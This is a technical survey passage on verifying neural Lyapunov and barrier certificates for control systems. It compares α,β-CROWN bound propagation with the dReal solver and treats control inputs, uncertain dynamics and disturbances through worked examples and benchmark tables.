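α,β-CROWN bounds a Lie derivative by adding the steps of the chain rule to the computation graph as extra nodes, much as automatic differentiation does, and then bounding the extended graph like any other function. The extra nodes include activation derivatives and many products.

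Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, supplied tighter bounds for the derivatives of tanh and the sigmoid. A verifier could already bound s(z) by combining its rules for tanh and squaring, but the errors of both steps add up. In the example above, this method, with tangents at the midpoints, proves only that the derivative is at least 0.38. Li, Zhong and colleagues instead bound s directly, using chords and tangents to its bell-shaped curve.

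The products are harder to bound tightly, and Li and colleagues attribute the verifier's difficulty in higher dimensions to them. In *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) bound them one layer at a time. They start with the derivative of the output layer, multiply by the derivative of the layer before it, and bound each product with the average of two McCormick inequalities. They also replace the vector field with its first-order Taylor expansion plus a box that provably contains the remainder. A final round of product bounds then gives bounds on the whole barrier condition that are affine in the state.

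### Splitting boxes and neurons

On a smaller box, every neuron has a narrower input range, so the lines fit more closely. For smooth functions, the gap between a curve and its lines shrinks with the square of the width. Halving a box's width therefore cuts the error to about a quarter, compared with half for interval arithmetic.

Linear bounds need far fewer boxes than interval arithmetic when the margin is thin. If the margin is m, interval arithmetic needs boxes of width about m/c, while linear bounds need boxes of width about √(m/C), where c and C are constants. If m/c and m/C are both 0.01, covering a six-dimensional unit box takes about 10¹² boxes with intervals and about 10⁶ with linear bounds. These counts ignore pruning, which can help dReal a lot. Linear bounds help less with a ReLU network, because their error at a kink shrinks only in proportion to the box width.

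The verifier can cut the longest side of the box, or the side with the largest product of width and coefficient in a, since the bound is most sensitive there. Vertovec and colleagues instead divide the domain into simplices (triangles in the plane, tetrahedra in space) and cut the longest edge. They argue that cuts parallel to the axes are less effective because a barrier condition ties several variables together.

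The α in α,β-CROWN stands for the slopes of the lines that bound each ReLU from below. Any slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the verifier can improve the slopes by gradient steps without risking a false proof. For |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) on [−1, 1], the lower bound is (α₁ − α₂)x. Slopes of 1 and 0 give a minimum of −1, while equal slopes give 0, the true minimum.

The β comes from splitting on neurons. The verifier can treat the states where a neuron's input a(x) is at least 0 separately from those where it is at most 0. In the first case, F(x) ≥ F(x) − βa(x) for every β ≥ 0, so a lower bound on the right side over the whole box is also a lower bound on F where a(x) ≥ 0. The verifier tunes β along with α. Neuron splits are essential for image networks, which have thousands of inputs. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, Li and colleagues,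 2024) notes that for control systems with few state variables, users normally configure the tool to split the state box instead.

The boxes don't depend on one another, which is why a graphics processor can bound so many of them in parallel.

### Verified, falsified or unknown

α,β-CROWN first runs a gradient search for a state that violates the condition. If it finds none, it computes one bound for the whole domain, and if that is inconclusive it starts splitting, with further searches inside the smaller boxes. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* lists three possible answers:

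- "Verified" means that the bounds prove the condition on every box.
- "Falsified" means that the search found a state that violates the condition. Since the search evaluates the original functions, this is a real counterexample up to rounding, which "delta-sat" doesn't promise.
- "Unknown" means that time ran out before either happened.

Many certificate conditions require at least one of several alternatives to hold at each point, for example that V(x) > c or that the Lie derivative is negative. A box passes if the bounds prove one of these alternatives throughout the box. Boxes that straddle the surface V = c therefore tend to need more splits.

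The guarantee behind a "verified" result also depends on the exact inequality in the code. The tutorial's first Lyapunov example checks that V(x⁺) − V(x) + 0.1V(x) < 10⁻⁶, where the 10⁻⁶ lets the check pass at the equilibrium. This guarantees only that V(x⁺) < 0.9V(x) + 10⁻⁶, so for trajectories that stay in the box, V is certain to fall only to about 10⁻⁵, which is practical stability.

Rounding errors can also lead to a false "verified" result. The theorem behind the bounds assumes exact real arithmetic, but α,β-CROWN computes them with ordinary PyTorch operations, which round to the nearest floating-point number rather than outwards as dReal does. A computed lower bound just above zero could therefore be just below zero in exact arithmetic. The possible error grows with the size of the terms. Near 20,000, neighbouring single-precision numbers are about 0.002 apart, so if terms of that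 size leave a margin of 0.0001, it is too small to show that the true bound is positive. Double precision or a larger required margin makes a false result less likely, but neither rules it out.

### How the method differs from dReal

dReal and α,β-CROWN both prove a certificate by covering the domain with boxes that can't contain a violation. dReal can also shrink a box by pruning, and a recent addition to α,β-CROWN called Clip-and-Verify does something similar with affine constraints.

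dReal's theory covers any computable function, while α,β-CROWN needs a linear relaxation for every operation in the graph. Its list includes division, exponentials, logarithms, trigonometric functions and all the common network layers, which is enough for most control models. It also offers an interface that copies dReal's commands, so users can switch solvers by changing one import line.

In theory, dReal always stops with an answer, while α,β-CROWN has no such guarantee. An example is x′ = −x(2 − x²)² with V = |x| on [0.1, 1.9]. The Lie derivative is negative everywhere except at √2, where it is zero, so the candidate is invalid, and trajectories that start above √2 never get past it. dReal must return "delta-sat" for every δ. In α,β-CROWN, no valid bound can clear a box that contains √2, and the gradient search can't land exactly on an irrational number, so the run normally ends as "unknown".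 In practice, dReal often hits a time limit too.

Li and colleagues measured the difference in speed on candidates for continuous-time systems. They train V, a network with a sigmoid output, together with a controller. The target comes from a theorem of Zubov, which describes a function that equals 0 at the equilibrium and rises to 1 exactly at the edge of the region of attraction. They draw training states from inside the current estimate of that region and from where V is close to 1, and enlarge the training box whenever converging trajectories leave it. A second stage removes counterexamples.

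The verifier then checks that V falls wherever c₁ ≤ V(x) ≤ c₂ and that trajectories can't leave through the faces of the box. Earlier methods found suitable levels by bisection, with a full run for each trial. This verifier instead searches for counterexamples in the box with the worst bound and raises c₁ or lowers c₂ to exclude any it finds. Boxes it has already cleared stay cleared, because narrowing this range of levels only makes the condition easier to satisfy.

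| System | State variables | dReal | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol | 2 | 39,265 s | 3.9 s |
| Double integrator | 2 | 359 s | 3.0 s |
| Pendulum, large torque | 2 | 1,480 s | 3.6 s |
| Pendulum, small torque | 2 | 1,709 s | 3.9 s |
| Path tracking, large input limit | 2 | 114 s | 3.8 s |
| Path tracking, small input limit | 2 | 142 s | 3.7 s |
| Cart and pole | 4 | no answer | 21 h |

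The speed-up ranges from about 30 to 10,000 times. The exact ratios depend on dReal's precision setting, which the paper doesn't give. They also reflect both tighter bounds and parallel hardware, so we can't tell how much each contributes. The method still slows down sharply with dimension. Adding two state variables increased the running time from four seconds to most of a day.

For a six-variable quadrotor, 58 hours of computation proved only that V decreases along trajectories in a shell of thickness 10⁻⁵ around V = 0.2. This makes the set V ≤ 0.2 invariant but doesn't show that trajectories converge. The paper claims much larger regions for three six-variable systems, but supports them with a gradient search that found no violation, not a proof. For a 12-variable quadrotor, the evidence is a sample of a million trajectories that all converged, which isn't a proof either.

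Li and colleagues also found a modelling error in the code for *Neural Lyapunov Control*. In the path-following example, the controller always outputs zero at the origin, but the vehicle needs a nonzero steering input to stay on a circle. The origin is therefore not an equilibrium, and they call the guarantee vacuous. They are right about convergence to the origin, but practical stability could still hold, because proving it doesn't require an equilibrium there.

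Vertovec and colleagues compared their barrier verifier with dReal on identical tanh networks, using a graphics card with only 6 GB of memory. On two candidates with two layers of 64 neurons, their method took 1.7 and 5.8 seconds, while dReal took 635 and 1,820 seconds. dReal timed out on two other networks. Their method verified the first, which also had two layers of 64 neurons, in 25 seconds, and the second, which had layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons, in 145 seconds. The larger network needed fewer regions than the smaller one, 9,142 against 25,446. The number of regions depends more on how close the condition comes to zero than on how many neurons the network has.

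### Training a candidate that is easy to verify

A candidate can satisfy its conditions everywhere and still take hours to verify, because training on counterexamples doesn't tighten the verifier's bounds. Linear bounds are differentiable in the network's weights, so training can tighten them directly, an approach called certified training.

Shi and colleagues apply it to discrete-time systems, using the same condition as Yang and colleagues. They train on boxes that cover the whole domain. For each box, the loss penalises the verifier's upper bound on the violation and, with a small weight, the worst violation that a gradient search finds. After every pass through the data, they halve each box that still fails, along the side that lowers the loss most. Another loss term rewards a large certified set, so that training can't satisfy the condition by shrinking the set to almost nothing.

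For a six-variable quadrotor, the training set grew from 46,336 boxes to 29 million. By the end of training, 95.6% of them passed without further splitting, and α,β-CROWN verified the rest. The final check starts from these boxes, so it doesn't have to split the domain again from scratch.

| Quadrotor | Method | Training | Verification | Size of certified set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 variables, full state known | Yang and colleagues | 8 min | 1.1 h | 3.29 |
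| 6 variables, full state known | certified training | 1.5 h | 49 s | 54.4 |
| 8 variables, state estimated | Yang and colleagues | 7.5 min | 8.9 h | 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 8 variables, state estimated | certified training | 2 h | 0.8 h | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |

In the first case, the total time rose from 1.24 to 1.51 hours, but the certified set is 16 times larger. In the second case, the total time fell from about 9 hours to 2.8. Without the saved boxes, verification didn't finish within 12 hours. The certified set is 164 times larger than before but still fills only about 0.1% of the domain.

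For both quadrotors, V is a quadratic function. The networks in these checks are the controller and, in the second case, a state estimator, each with eight neurons per hidden layer. The results therefore cover neural controllers but don't show how well the method would work with a neural V of that dimension. The paper does use neural Lyapunov functions for the pendulum and path-tracking systems, where verification takes a few seconds.

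### Splitting along a whole trajectory

The same methods can prove safety for a limited time without a certificate. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) chains up to 50 time steps of a controlled system into one computation graph. The bounds on a later state are then affine in the initial state, so they capture how the two vary together. The paper's tool, CLIPPER, checks whether every trajectory reaches a goal set and avoids unsafe states along the way. It handled ten of twelve competition benchmarks.

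CLIPPER can cut the set of initial states, the range of an intermediate state, or the range of a neuron. In a test on two systems with 96 pieces each, allowing cuts at intermediate states made the computed set of final states 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than allowing cuts only in the initial set did, and took 15% to 25% more time.

Akinwande and colleagues also compared bounding a compound term in the dynamics as a unit with bounding its parts separately. For a vehicle model with terms such as speed times the cosine of the heading, bounding the whole term took 12 seconds, compared with 88 for separate bounds on the cosine and the product, but the resulting set of states was 3.3 times larger. For the derivative of tanh, however, bounding the whole function gave the tighter result.

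A proof of this kind ends at the last time step, whereas a barrier certificate covers all future times.

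## What changes when the control input is left open?

With a fixed controller, a certificate's condition must hold at every state under the controller's input. A control Lyapunov or barrier function only requires that some admissible input satisfy the condition at each state. A counterexample is therefore a state where every admissible input fails, which the falsification queries used so far can't express. For many systems, though, we can work out the best input by hand and remove the input variable from the query before running the solver.

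### A second quantifier

Write the system as x′ = F(x, u), with u in a set U of admissible inputs. V is a control Lyapunov function on D if V is zero at the origin, positive elsewhere, and

for every x ≠ 0 in D there is a u in U with ∇V(x)·F(x, u) < 0.

The negation of that last condition is

there is an x ≠ 0 in D such that ∇V(x)·F(x, u) ≥ 0 for every u in U.

In an ordinary query, the solver may choose the value of every variable. If we list the input u alongside the state x, the solver looks for a state and an input that together make V rise, and most systems have many such pairs. Take x′ = x + u with |u| ≤ 1 and V = x², which changes at the rate 2x² + 2xu. At x = 0.5, the solver can pick u = 1, which makes V rise at a rate of 1.5, even though u = −1 would make it fall at a rate of 0.5. An "unsat" answer would prove that V falls under every admissible input, which is the right requirement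 for a disturbance but far too strict for a control.

### Removing the input by hand

Most of this literature assumes control-affine dynamics, x′ = f(x) + g(x)u, where g(x) is a matrix with one column per input. The rate of change of V is then

L_f V(x) + L_g V(x)·u.

Here L_f V = ∇V·f is the rate of change of V with no input, and each entry of L_g V = ∇V·g gives one input's effect on that rate. The rate is linear in u, so the best input is easy to find.

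**Box limits, |uᵢ| ≤ mᵢ.** Each input should sit at its limit, with the sign opposite to its entry in L_g V. The decrease condition becomes

L_f V(x) − Σᵢ mᵢ·|(L_g V(x))ᵢ| < 0.

This condition contains no u, so its negation is an ordinary query. dReal accepts absolute values, and Vertovec and colleagues apply their linear bounds to the same kind of term, one input at a time.

If the allowed inputs form a bounded polytope, a linear function of the input has its minimum at a vertex. A violation is therefore a state where L_f V + L_g V·v ≥ 0 at every vertex v. A box with ten inputs has 1,024 vertices, so the closed form is much shorter where it applies.

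**Unbounded inputs.** Wherever L_g V(x) is nonzero, a large enough input makes V fall as fast as we like. Only the other states matter, and the query is

there is an x ≠ 0 in D with L_g V(x) = 0 and L_f V(x) ≥ 0.

In the scalar example, L_f V = 2x² and L_g V = 2x. With unbounded inputs, V passes everywhere because 2x is zero only at the origin, and u = −2x is one input that works. With |u| ≤ 1, the condition is 2x² − 2|x| < 0, which holds only for 0 < |x| < 1. At x = 1.5, even the strongest inward input, u = −1, leaves the state moving outwards at a speed of 0.5. A certificate for unbounded inputs therefore isn't enough for a motor with limited torque.

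These shortcuts rely on continuous time. In discrete time, the condition involves V(f(x) + g(x)u), which usually isn't linear in u. For x⁺ = 1.1x + u with |u| ≤ 1 and V = |x|, the two extreme inputs take x = 0.1 to 1.11 and −0.89, both farther from zero, while u = −0.11 takes it to zero. Checking only the extreme inputs would therefore reject a valid candidate.

### What delta does to the equality

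The weakening replaces L_g V(x) = 0 with |L_g V(x)| ≤ δ. An "unsat" result is still a proof, but the solver may now reject a candidate because of states where the input has a weak but nonzero effect.

For the system x′ = x + x²u with V = x², L_f V = 2x² and L_g V = 2x³, so the original query has no solution. With δ = 0.001, every state with |x| ≤ 0.079 solves the weakened query. A "delta-sat" answer there is spurious, but states near the origin are still hard to control. V falls only if xu < −1, so the input has to exceed 1/|x| in size, which is 20 at x = 0.05 and grows without limit as x approaches 0. Under any bound |u| ≤ m, trajectories that start within 1/m of the origin move away from it.

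An "unsat" result also doesn't limit how large the inputs must be. For a single input, we can get a limit by choosing a threshold η > 0 and searching for a state with |L_g V| ≤ η and L_f V ≥ 0. If none exists, zero input is enough wherever |L_g V| ≤ η, and an input of magnitude slightly above M/η is enough elsewhere, where M is the largest value of |L_f V| on D. If the actual input limits are known, though, it is simpler to include them in the query from the start.

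### Trading "for all inputs" for "there are multipliers"

For an input set with many vertices, linear duality is an alternative. Zhang, Vorobeychik and colleagues (2023), in *Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions*, use it for barrier conditions, and it works in the same way for Lyapunov functions. Suppose the admissible inputs are those with Au ≤ c. At a fixed state, the decrease condition and the input limits are all linear inequalities in u. Farkas' lemma says that such a system has no solution exactly when some nonnegative combination of the inequalities is a contradiction. The query becomes

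there are an x ≠ 0 in D and a vector y ≥ 0 with yᵀA = −L_g V(x) and y·c ≤ L_f V(x).

A solution y refutes the candidate because every admissible u satisfies L_g V·u = −yᵀAu ≥ −y·c ≥ −L_f V, so no admissible u makes V fall. In the scalar example, the limits u ≤ 1 and −u ≤ 1 give the conditions y₁ − y₂ = −2x and y₁ + y₂ ≤ 2x². At x = 1.5, y = (0, 3) satisfies both. For 0 < |x| < 1, no y ≥ 0 satisfies both, because the first condition makes y₁ + y₂ at least 2|x|, which is more than 2x².

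The solver now has one extra unknown, a multiplier, for each face of U. Ten inputs with box limits add 20 unknowns, compared with 1,024 vertex conditions. A delta-complete solver also needs bounded ranges for the multipliers. If zero input lies strictly inside U, every entry of c is positive, and the second condition bounds them.

### Fixing a controller

Substituting a learned controller u = π(x), as Chang and colleagues do, removes the inner quantifier for any form of dynamics, but a rejection may then be due to the controller rather than the candidate.

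Zhang and colleagues checked a 32-neuron barrier function B for an aircraft that has to avoid a tree trunk, together with a hand-designed steering law. dReal returned a counterexample just inside the boundary of the safe set. B rises there at a rate of 1.30 under the steering law but falls at a rate of 0.0095 with no steering, so the steering law is at fault at that state rather than the barrier function.

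Their own check does not fix a controller. In operation, a safety filter replaces the nominal controller's input with the closest admissible input that satisfies the barrier condition.

### Leaving both quantifiers to the solver

If none of these methods applies, the solver has to handle "there is an x such that for every u" directly. The theory of Gao and colleagues covers any mix of quantifiers over bounded ranges, and Kong, Solar-Lezama and Gao (2018), in *Delta-Decision Procedures for Exists-Forall Problems over the Reals*, built a practical algorithm on top of dReal. It runs the usual loop of pruning and splitting on x, and uses the inner "for every u" as one more way to prune. For a control Lyapunov function, pruning a box of states goes like this:

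1. Search for an input u* that makes V fall at some state in the box. This is a counterexample to "every input fails".
2. Improve u* with a local optimiser, so that V falls faster.
3. Fix u = u* and remove states where V falls under that input.
4. Repeat until the box is empty, no such input exists, or the box stops shrinking.

For x′ = x + u with |u| ≤ 1 on the box [0.1, 0.9], the search might find u* = −0.5. V falls under this input for x < 0.5, so only [0.5, 0.9] would remain. The local optimiser moves u* to −1, under which V falls for all x < 1. This eliminates the whole box in one round, and the result is "unsat", which proves the candidate on that box. On 24 global optimisation problems, the optimiser made the algorithm faster on 21, once by a factor of about 250.

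The search in step 1 has its own tolerance, so it could return an input under which V doesn't fall. Fixing that input might remove nothing, and the solver could end with "delta-sat" on a box that contains no near-solution. Kong and colleagues therefore require V to change at a rate of at most −ε and search with a smaller tolerance δ′, where δ′ < ε < δ. Any input found then makes V fall at a rate of at least ε − δ′. If the search proves that no such input exists, V never falls faster than ε in that box, which is within the δ that the final answer allows. In their experiments, ε is 0.99δ and δ′ is 0.98δ.

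### Searching for the certificate itself

Kong and colleagues instead used the algorithm to search for a Lyapunov function. They fixed a quadratic template and asked whether some coefficients satisfy the conditions at all states. Here a successful search returns "delta-sat", which guarantees only that some coefficients satisfy the relaxed conditions. The resulting function is therefore still a candidate and has to go through the falsification query.

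For the damped pendulum x₁′ = x₂, x₂′ = −sin(x₁) − x₂, the search took 44 seconds at δ = 0.05 and returned, after rounding,

V = 35.7x₁² + 40.7x₁x₂ + 84.4x₂²

for states between 0.1 and 1 from the origin. This one can be rechecked by hand. Let s = sin(x₁)/x₁, which lies between 0.84 and 1 on the unit disc (with s = 1 at x₁ = 0). The Lie derivative is

−40.7s·x₁² − (168.8s − 30.7)·x₁x₂ − 128.1x₂².

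For a fixed s, this is negative at every nonzero state if (168.8s − 30.7)² < 4 × 40.7 × 128.1 × s. The inequality holds at s = 0.84 and at s = 1. The left side minus the right is convex in s, so the inequality also holds everywhere in between. The function is therefore a certificate on the whole disc, including the hole the search left out.

The system in the second example is x₁′ = x₂, x₂′ = −x₂ − (2 + sin t)x₁, whose stiffness varies with time. The search returned V = 90.3x₁² + 54.7x₁x₂ + 50.5x₂² after 27 seconds. V decreases for t between 0.1 and 1, the range in the query, but at t = π/2 and the state (0.4, −0.8), it rises at a rate of about 0.8. The function therefore doesn't prove that the system is stable, and a recheck over a full period of the sine would have shown this.

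### One input for every region at a corner

ReLU functions add a difficulty at their kinks. Zhang and colleagues illustrate it with B = |x₁| + |x₂| − 1, an unbounded input, and the system

x₁′ = x₁ + u and x₂′ = −x₁ + 5x₂.

In each of the four activation regions, the first entry of the gradient is 1 or −1, so L_g B is never zero and every region passes when checked separately. But the input acts only on x₁, and at the corner (0, 1) the state moves upwards at a speed of 5. To stop B from rising, we need u ≤ −5 in the right-hand region and u ≥ 5 in the left-hand region. No input satisfies both conditions, so the trajectory leaves the safe set.

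If the controller is locally Lipschitz, a single input must satisfy the conditions for both regions, even though the trajectory enters only one of them. The closed loop is then an ordinary system, and the test of Ren and colleagues requires its velocity at a boundary point to satisfy the condition for every region the surface cuts through there. That velocity comes from one input, π(x).

For box limits, duality again turns this into a query without u. No common input exists at x exactly when some weighted average p of the gradients of those regions satisfies

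p·f(x) − Σᵢ mᵢ·|(p·g(x))ᵢ| > 0.

The weights become extra unknowns for the solver. At (0, 1), the average of (1, 1) and (−1, 1) is p = (0, 1), which cancels the input and leaves p·f = 5, so raising the limits mᵢ would not help. Checking the vertices of U isn't enough, because the only inputs that satisfy the conditions for several regions at once may lie inside U.

The condition that Zhang and colleagues call exact is weaker. At each boundary point it asks for some region and some input such that the velocity stays in that region and B doesn't rise there. They treat a common input as a sufficient condition only. The two conditions can differ at corners that point inwards. Let the safe set be x₁ ≥ 0 or x₂ ≥ 0, so B = −max(x₁, x₂), and take

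x₁′ = u − 0.5 and x₂′ = −u − 0.5, with |u| ≤ 1.

Safety requires u ≥ 0.5 on the edge below the origin and u ≤ −0.5 on the edge to its left. At the corner, u = 1 gives the velocity (0.5, −1.5), which stays in the safe set, so the weaker condition holds everywhere. But any controller that keeps the set invariant has to jump at the corner, so it can't be continuous. If sensor noise makes the controller switch rapidly between 1 and −1, the average velocity is (−0.5, −0.5), which points into the unsafe set.

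The proof relies on Nagumo's theorem, which requires the closed-loop system to have unique trajectories. A discontinuous controller doesn't guarantee this, so I take "exact" to describe which velocities are available at the boundary, not a controller that someone could deploy.

### How large a network these checks handle

The 2023 method first covers the state space with small cubes and uses linear bounds to find the cubes that the surface B = 0 might cross. It then lists the activation regions inside those cubes and solves a nonlinear program for each region and each intersection of regions. Listing the regions takes most of the time. For the aircraft network with two layers of 64 neurons, it took all but 18 seconds of the 3.3-hour check. The network for a six-variable spacecraft, with 32 neurons per layer, had 207,405 regions and took 3.9 hours to check. dReal returned no result after six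 hours on any of the aircraft networks, although it was slightly faster than the 2023 method on the smallest two-variable network, which had 20 neurons.

*SEEV* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) reduces the number of regions during training. Its loss groups samples near the surface into clusters and penalises differences in activation patterns within each cluster. For a spacecraft network with four layers of eight neurons, the strongest penalty cut the number of regions along the surface from 6,371 to 627 without changing the share of the safe region that the certified set covered.

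The SEEV verifier follows the surface from one region to the next instead of searching cubes, and runs easy tests before hard ones. For example, where regions meet, it first checks whether zero input satisfies the conditions in all of them. The table compares it with the 2023 method on the same networks.

| System | State variables | Control input | Layers × neurons | 2023 method | SEEV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
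| Darboux | 2 | no | 2 × 512 | 631 s | 3.3 s |
| Aircraft | 3 | yes | 1 × 128 | 207 s | 20.6 s |
| Aircraft | 3 | yes | 4 × 16 | 36.7 s | 0.65 s |
| Spacecraft | 6 | yes | 4 × 8 | 299 s | 60.1 s |
| Eighth-order linear system | 8 | no | 4 × 16 | over 3 h | 22.4 s |

The most striking rows, the first and the last, are for systems without a control input, so there is no inner quantifier to remove. These rows compare how fast each method lists regions. On the spacecraft, where the input matters, the speedup is a factor of five, and intersections took 14 of the 60 seconds.

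*Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) checks the barrier conditions while the system runs, instead of checking the whole surface in advance. Its monitor bounds the states the system could reach within a short horizon and checks the conditions only on those states, without access to the controller. Each check has to finish before the next observation, and the guarantee extends only to the end of the horizon.

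### From an input at each state to a continuous controller

If the control Lyapunov function V is smooth, the dynamics are control-affine and the input set is convex, a continuous controller that makes V fall exists away from the equilibrium. Artstein proved this kind of result in 1983. The inputs that make V fall at each state form a convex set, and because the decrease condition is a strict inequality, each of them also works at nearby states. Blending the inputs chosen at neighbouring states therefore gives a continuous controller.

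In 1989 Sontag gave an explicit formula for unbounded inputs. For a single input, with a = L_f V and b = L_g V, it is

u = −(a + √(a² + b⁴))/b where b ≠ 0, and u = 0 where b = 0.

Under Sontag's formula, V falls at the rate √(a² + b⁴), where a and b are defined by V′ = a + bu. For x′ = x + u and V = x², the formula gives u = −(1 + √5)x.

Continuity at the equilibrium also requires that arbitrarily small inputs suffice near it. The system x′ = x + x²u fails this condition because its inputs have to grow like 1/|x| as x approaches 0. For ReLU functions, a continuous controller may not exist even away from the equilibrium, as in the example of the inward corner. Where regions meet, the safety filter of Zhang and colleagues solves one problem per region and takes the best result, so its input can jump there too.

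The closed form for box limits also assumes that the input can jump at the origin. For x′ = x + u with |u| ≤ 1, it uses the input −1 for every positive x and 1 for every negative x. This makes the decrease condition easier to check. With δ = 0.001, an excluded radius just above 0.0005 is enough to guarantee "unsat". Under the continuous controller u = −2x, cut off at −1 and 1, V still falls for 0 < |x| < 1, but near the origin it falls only at the rate 2x², so the radius has to be above 0.022. A proof that a suitable input exists at each state therefore doesn't replace a check of the controller that will actually run.

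## What is proved when the dynamics are uncertain or disturbed?

A certificate is a theorem about the vector field f in the query. If the real system has different dynamics, the theorem doesn't apply to it, however exact the solver is. *Neural Lyapunov Control for Nonlinear Systems with Unstructured Uncertainties* (Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2023) shows this with a simulated pendulum of 1 kg and 0.5 m that is modelled as 0.8 kg and 0.4 m. Four trajectories of the true pendulum diverge even though they start inside the region of attraction estimated by an earlier method, which did not account for model error.

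To account for uncertainty, the query can include a range of possible dynamics. An "unsat" answer then rules out counterexamples for every system in that range, so the guarantee applies to the real system only if its dynamics are in the range.

### The worst disturbance in closed form

Suppose x′ = f(x) + d, where each component of the disturbance d can vary over time but never exceeds e in absolute value. V then changes at the rate ∇V·f plus the sum of dᵢ·∂V/∂xᵢ. As with a control input under box limits, the extreme case is at the limits, but here each dᵢ takes the sign that raises V and adds e·|∂V/∂xᵢ|. V therefore falls under every admissible disturbance exactly when

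∇V(x)·f(x) + e·‖∇V(x)‖₁ < 0,

where the 1-norm ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. This condition contains no d, so the falsification query needs no extra variables.

If the bound is on the Euclidean length of d, the 2-norm replaces the 1-norm. Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026) use this version in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*. They assume the bound is known and let it depend on the state.

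For a barrier function, the robust condition is ∇B·f + e·‖∇B‖₁ < 0 wherever B = 0. With x′ = −x + x³ and B = |x| − 0.9, the left side is −0.171 + e, so the condition holds for any disturbance below 0.171. Moving the surface to |x| = 0.577, where the inward speed is greatest, raises the limit to about 0.385. When the condition holds, no trajectory enters the unsafe set, which is the same conclusion as without a disturbance.

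The solver's own tolerance provides none of this, because delta perturbs the formula and not the system.

### Settling near the equilibrium

A Lyapunov function proves less under a constant disturbance bound. For V = |x| and |d| ≤ 0.1, the robust condition in the scalar example is

−|x|(1 − x²) + 0.1 < 0,

which holds for |x| between about 0.101 and 0.946. On the slightly smaller range from 0.11 to 0.94, the margin is at least 0.0086, so a solver with δ = 0.001 must return "unsat". Every trajectory that starts with |x| ≤ 0.94 therefore reaches |x| ≤ 0.11 in finite time and stays there.

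The state need not reach zero. A constant push of d = 0.1 moves the equilibrium to 0.101, and the state settles there. The outer limit also reflects how the system behaves, since under the same push a trajectory that starts at 0.95 moves outwards and diverges. A better V wouldn't help with either limit, because the disturbed system itself can fail to converge. By contrast, the neighbourhood excluded in the section on the equilibrium was mostly due to the solver, and more precision could shrink it.

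This is practical stability again, and its standard formal version is uniform ultimate boundedness. It requires constants b and c such that, for every a < c, trajectories that start within a of the origin are within b of it after some time T and stay there. T may depend on a and b but not on the starting time. Wei and colleagues (2026) compute b from the radius μ outside which V decreases. If V lies between α₁(‖x‖) and α₂(‖x‖), where α₁ and α₂ are increasing functions, then b = α₁⁻¹(α₂(μ)), provided b < c. For V = |x|, b equals μ, but elongated level sets make it larger, as they did for the excluded neighbourhood.

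This result covers one size of disturbance. Input-to-state stability covers all sizes by requiring V to fall whenever ‖x‖ is at least ρ(‖d‖), where ρ is an increasing function with ρ(0) = 0 and ‖d‖ is the largest size the disturbance reaches. In the scalar example, 1 − x² is at least 0.75 for |x| ≤ 0.5, so V falls there whenever |x| > |d|/0.75. Disturbances of up to 0.1 leave the state within about 0.134 of the origin, and those of up to 0.001 leave it within 0.00134. If the disturbance dies away, the state converges to zero, which the proof for e = 0.1 alone doesn't show.

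### Uncertain parameters as extra variables

Sometimes the uncertainty is in a parameter, such as a mass or a friction coefficient. The solver can treat the parameter p as another unknown and search for a pair (x, p) at which the decrease condition fails.

Take x′ = −x + px³ with p between 0.8 and 1.2. V = |x| decreases for every such p when 0 < |x| < 0.913, and trajectories from this range converge to zero. If we instead treat the mismatch (p − 1)x³ as a disturbance of up to 0.2, we can prove decrease only for |x| between about 0.209 and 0.879. This loses some of the range and all of the convergence, because the constant bound ignores the fact that the mismatch vanishes at the origin. (A state-dependent bound of 0.2|x|³ would recover the full result.)

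The proof also holds if p changes over time, because the same V works for every value of p. Requiring a single V is stricter than necessary when p is unknown but fixed, because each value could then have its own Lyapunov function.

Each parameter adds one more dimension to split. In continuous time, we can avoid this when f is affine in the parameters, because the worst case is then at a corner of the parameter box. In discrete time this shortcut usually fails, as it did for control inputs, so the disturbance w normally has to stay in the query.

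*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* gives a discrete-time condition for invariance under bounded disturbances. Suppose V would fall by a fraction κ per step without the disturbance, and the disturbance adds at most κρ to V. If V ≤ ρ at one step, its value at the next step is at most (1 − κ)ρ + κρ = ρ. The trajectory therefore stays in the sub-level set, though it may not converge.

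*Safe and Robust Domains of Attraction for Discrete-Time Systems* (Serry, Fitzsimmons and Liu, 2026) proves convergence by joining a network to a quadratic function that works near the origin for every disturbance. In the shell between two levels of the network, α,β-CROWN has to prove that, for every state and disturbance w, the network's value falls by a fixed amount, the state is safe and the next state stays in the box. Under a further condition, no step from the inner set can jump past the outer level.

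They compared networks trained with the disturbance against networks trained on a nominal model in which w is fixed at the centre of its range. The times are presumably in seconds.

| System | State variables | Uncertain quantity | Robust training, w fixed | Robust training, all w | Nominal training, all w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-machine power system | 2 | damping, 0.25 to 0.75 | 17.2 | 19.5 | failed |
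| System with slow convergence | 2 | coefficient, 1 to 2 | 15.7 | 38.6 | 22.9 |
| Rod with saturated torque | 3 | pivot position, within 4% of the rod's length | 23.4 | 43.0 | failed |

All three nominally trained networks passed when w was fixed, and their certified regions were larger than those of the robust networks. Two of the three failed over the full range of w. Verification took 1.1 to 2.5 times as long with w as an extra variable, although the certified regions also differ between the two checks. The guarantee holds only if w always stays in its stated range, and Serry and colleagues take that range as given.

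### The input must come before the disturbance

When the control input is not fixed, the condition has three quantifiers: for every state, there is an input that makes V decrease under every disturbance. The order matters because the controller must act without knowing the disturbance.

Suppose x′ = x + pu, where p is 1 or −1 depending on which way a motor is wired, which we don't know, and take V = x². If we knew p, the input u = −2px would make V fall at the rate 2x². Without knowing p, any input we choose makes V rise at a rate of at least 2x² under one of the two wirings. A query that lets the input depend on p would therefore accept V, even though no controller that sees only x can make V fall under both wirings.

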